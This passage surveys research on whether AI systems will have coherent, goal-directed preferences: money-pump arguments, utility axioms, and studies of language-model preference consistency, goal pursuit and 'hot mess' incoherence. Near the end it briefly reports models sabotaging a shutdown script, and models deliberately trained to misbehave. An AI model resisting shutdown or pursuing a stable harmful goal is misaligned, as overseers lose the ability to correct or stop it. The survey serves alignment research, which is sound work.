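Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) blocks this escape by changing the order of the offers. The traveller can pay €1 now to keep Athens, or wait. If she waits, she can take Berlin or wait again. If she waits again, she can have Cairo or Athens for free. At the last step she would choose Cairo, so at the second step she would take Berlin rather than end up with Cairo. At the start she is therefore choosing between Berlin and Athens minus €1, and she pays €1 to keep Athens, which she could have had for free by waiting twice and then choosing it.

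### Must a capable system rank everything?

Critics of the argument reply that the theorems its supporters cite don't establish what the argument needs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone acts as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if her preferences obey four axioms, but their theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorem concerns losses but constrains only credences. Money-pump arguments connect losses with preferences, but only with extra assumptions about how people choose.

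The most disputed axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A museum curator might have no preference between a painting and a manuscript. If she were indifferent, adding £10 to the painting would make her prefer it. But she might still have no preference, because the two are so hard to compare.

No utility function fits this curator's preferences. She has no preference between the manuscript and the painting, so the function would have to give them the same number. She also has no preference between the manuscript and the painting with £10, so it would have to give those the same number too. The painting would then have the same number with or without the £10, but she prefers the painting with £10 to the painting alone.

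She could lose £10 by swapping the painting with £10 for the manuscript, then swapping the manuscript for the painting alone. Neither swap would go against her preferences, but her preferences don't require her to make either one. She can avoid the loss by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the painting with £10, she would then keep the manuscript. Following this rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her preferences don't run in circles and she can foresee the trades and work back from the last one. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against her as they stand.

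The argument seems right that avoiding sure losses doesn't logically require a complete ranking, but it is less clear what AI systems will do. The curator's rule requires her to remember what she has turned down, and a model that handled the two swaps in separate conversations would have no record of the first. Its developers could give it that record or train it to rank everything, and the argument doesn't show which they would choose.

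### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection, that an advanced AI that maximises expected utility need not be goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. If the utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises utility perfectly. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been exploited by a money pump, because she wanted the round trip.

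This depends on what the utility function is allowed to value. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a toy theorem about agents that care only about the final state of the world. Suppose there are three possible states, and an agent can move between any two of them at each step but always stays where it is. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is better. The agent's behaviour is therefore optimal in every state only if all three are equally good, in which case any other behaviour would be optimal too.

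So consistency rules out some behaviour once we fix what an agent cares about. But the theorem doesn't show that an AI system will care only about final states. It also doesn't involve credences, because the result of every move is certain.

Grace replies to Shah that the objection confuses what is possible with what is likely. It may be possible to describe any behaviour as coherent, but the system producing it can still have conflicting preferences. In one example, an assistant agrees to pay $5 a week for a gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up all access except evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant really wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to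 change and its developers have a reason to change it. A more consistent competitor would also have an advantage over it.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because inconsistency wastes effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans will probably achieve less than one that sticks to any one of them. But Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and it hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. If a system has nothing like preferences, the pressure may not apply to it. Dragonevskiy's betting penalty, for instance, made small models' credences more coherent without rewarding them for preferring one outcome to another.

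### Are models' preferences consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They looked for cycles like the traveller's. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter that would if a model chose by flipping a coin.

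They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. The fitted functions predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. In a test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

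These results concern preferences rather than credences, because a model can choose between a parrot and some other outcome without estimating any probabilities. A model with no cycles in its preferences could still give a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing credences when they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of individual candidates winning. The two utilities were closer in more capable models. But a mismatch could come from the model's credences or its preferences.

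Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms directly.

| Axiom | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask for the same choice twice, with the options in reverse order | The answer changes, or the model can't decide |
| Transitivity | Ask for all three choices among three options | The preferences form a cycle |
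| Continuity | Offer $20, or a *p* per cent chance of $30 and otherwise $10, for 21 values of *p* | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | Mix two gambles with the same third gamble | The preference reverses |

Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several model families. But the continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model can pass them by calculating expected values, without wanting money. When one small reasoning model had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money, concluded that it should say it was indifferent, and then chose the $30. The completeness test also penalises answers like the curator's, which need not lead to any loss.

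Instructions could change the models' preferences without making them much less consistent. When Tak and colleagues told models to act as though they felt mild fear, the models never gambled, but their compliance with the axioms fell only modestly.

Andrews proposes separate tests for credences, for preferences, and for the two together. The preference test uses purchases. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys five bananas at $2 each when apples cost $1, and five apples at $2 each when bananas cost $1. On each trip she could have bought the other basket for $5, so her first choice implies that she prefers the bananas and her second that she prefers the apples. Her score is the fraction of their original size to which her budgets would have to shrink before this conflict disappeared. Here it is 0.5, and a score of 1 means no conflict. In experiments by Yiting Chen and others (2023), which Andrews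 cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments, though it was tested with only two goods and relatively few budgets.

A model could pass the tests for credences and preferences and still fail to connect the two. It might give rain a probability of 0.9 and then spend its whole insurance budget on cover against dry weather. Andrews's third test checks for this kind of failure, but a model that passed it could still have terrible beliefs and aims.

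### From preferences to goals

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Preference cycles were again rarer in more capable models. The models also had some strong preferences that nobody is likely to have intended. Other things being equal, they would choose a question only about one time in seven if the user wouldn't want to hear the honest answer.

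This shows that models are disposed to choose some tasks over others, but not that they will work towards the outcomes they rank highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would do so. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used for fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low.

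Judges who couldn't see which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because work produced after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also took some account of the promised outcomes, since their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. But a system trying to bring about the outcomes it ranked highly should have tried harder when its work could help.

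The preferences may also be fragile. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), they change with the context in which people use a model. Ajayi and others (2026) found that a model that chooses one option over another often fails to choose an improved version of that option.

We can test directly for a goal, without knowing a system's credences about things like rain, by changing its circumstances and checking whether it still pursues the same outcome. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model that did best on the stock questions, to reach a square in a maze. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to how well it did. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed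 the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The model mostly pursued the goal in its instructions, but it sometimes picked up an object that only looked useful.

### When answers change from run to run

Some researchers use "incoherent" in a different sense, to describe a model whose behaviour varies unpredictably when they repeat the same task. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. In a small survey, some scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence, though the raters disagreed widely about what counted as coherent.

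*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tested the idea by splitting models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a claim is true and a model gives it a probability of 0.5 on every run. Its squared error is 0.25, all of it bias, so the share is 0. If the model instead answers 1 on half the runs and 0 on the other half, its average squared error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so the share is 0.5.

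This measure can give the opposite result from exploitability. A model that always gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has no variance, but an opponent can make a Dutch book against it. Another model might give 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to no rain on one run, then 0.1 and 0.9 on the next. Its credences are coherent within each run but vary widely between runs.

On multiple-choice, coding and safety tasks, the variance share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though their accuracy was similar. In larger models, the share was lower on easy questions but level or higher on the hardest ones, though the increase was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

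*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance does not show how large the error is. If the variance is 0.001 and the bias term is 0.000001, then 99.9 per cent of the error is variance, but the system hardly makes any errors and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A reply on behalf of the "Hot Mess" team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of the team's writing overstated what the measurements meant for alignment.

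*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size on the same data. It also argues that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the answers. In one case it cites, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. This looked like a desire to survive, but the sabotage largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task.

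To avoid both problems, they wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious good answers, and asked each one 20 times. Leading models took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. But some models that researchers had trained to misbehave often contradicted themselves. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals, and usually count how often the models give bad answers. That count can't distinguish a model with a stable bad goal from one that keeps changing character.

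### Inferring goals from exploitability

A high exploitability score doesn't show that a system lacks goals or can't do harm. A system that acts on its incoherent credences may waste resources, as the swimming-pool company did, which would make it less effective. But someone planning a burglary could have very incoherent credences about football and still know when the guard goes home. The incoherence can also be dangerous in itself, because an outsider could use it to drain an account that the system manages.

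Sohl-Dickstein allows that more intelligent systems could be less coherent and still achieve more. This could happen if a system's effectiveness is its ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 and a fraction of 0.5 would have an effectiveness of 5, while one with an ability of 100 and a fraction of 0.2 would have an effectiveness of 20. A comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that an argument for safety from incoherence seems to assume that an agent can be harmed only by something more coherent than itself. People can harm sea anemones, even though people may well be the less coherent of the two.

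A model with a low score could have any goal or none. If its credences were coherent across thousands of separate conversations, on subjects where nobody had trained it to be coherent, that would suggest it had a stable picture of the world. Such a picture would be as useful to a system that only answers questions as to one carrying out a long plan. To find out whether the model had a goal, testers would still need to change its circumstances and see which outcomes it kept bringing about.
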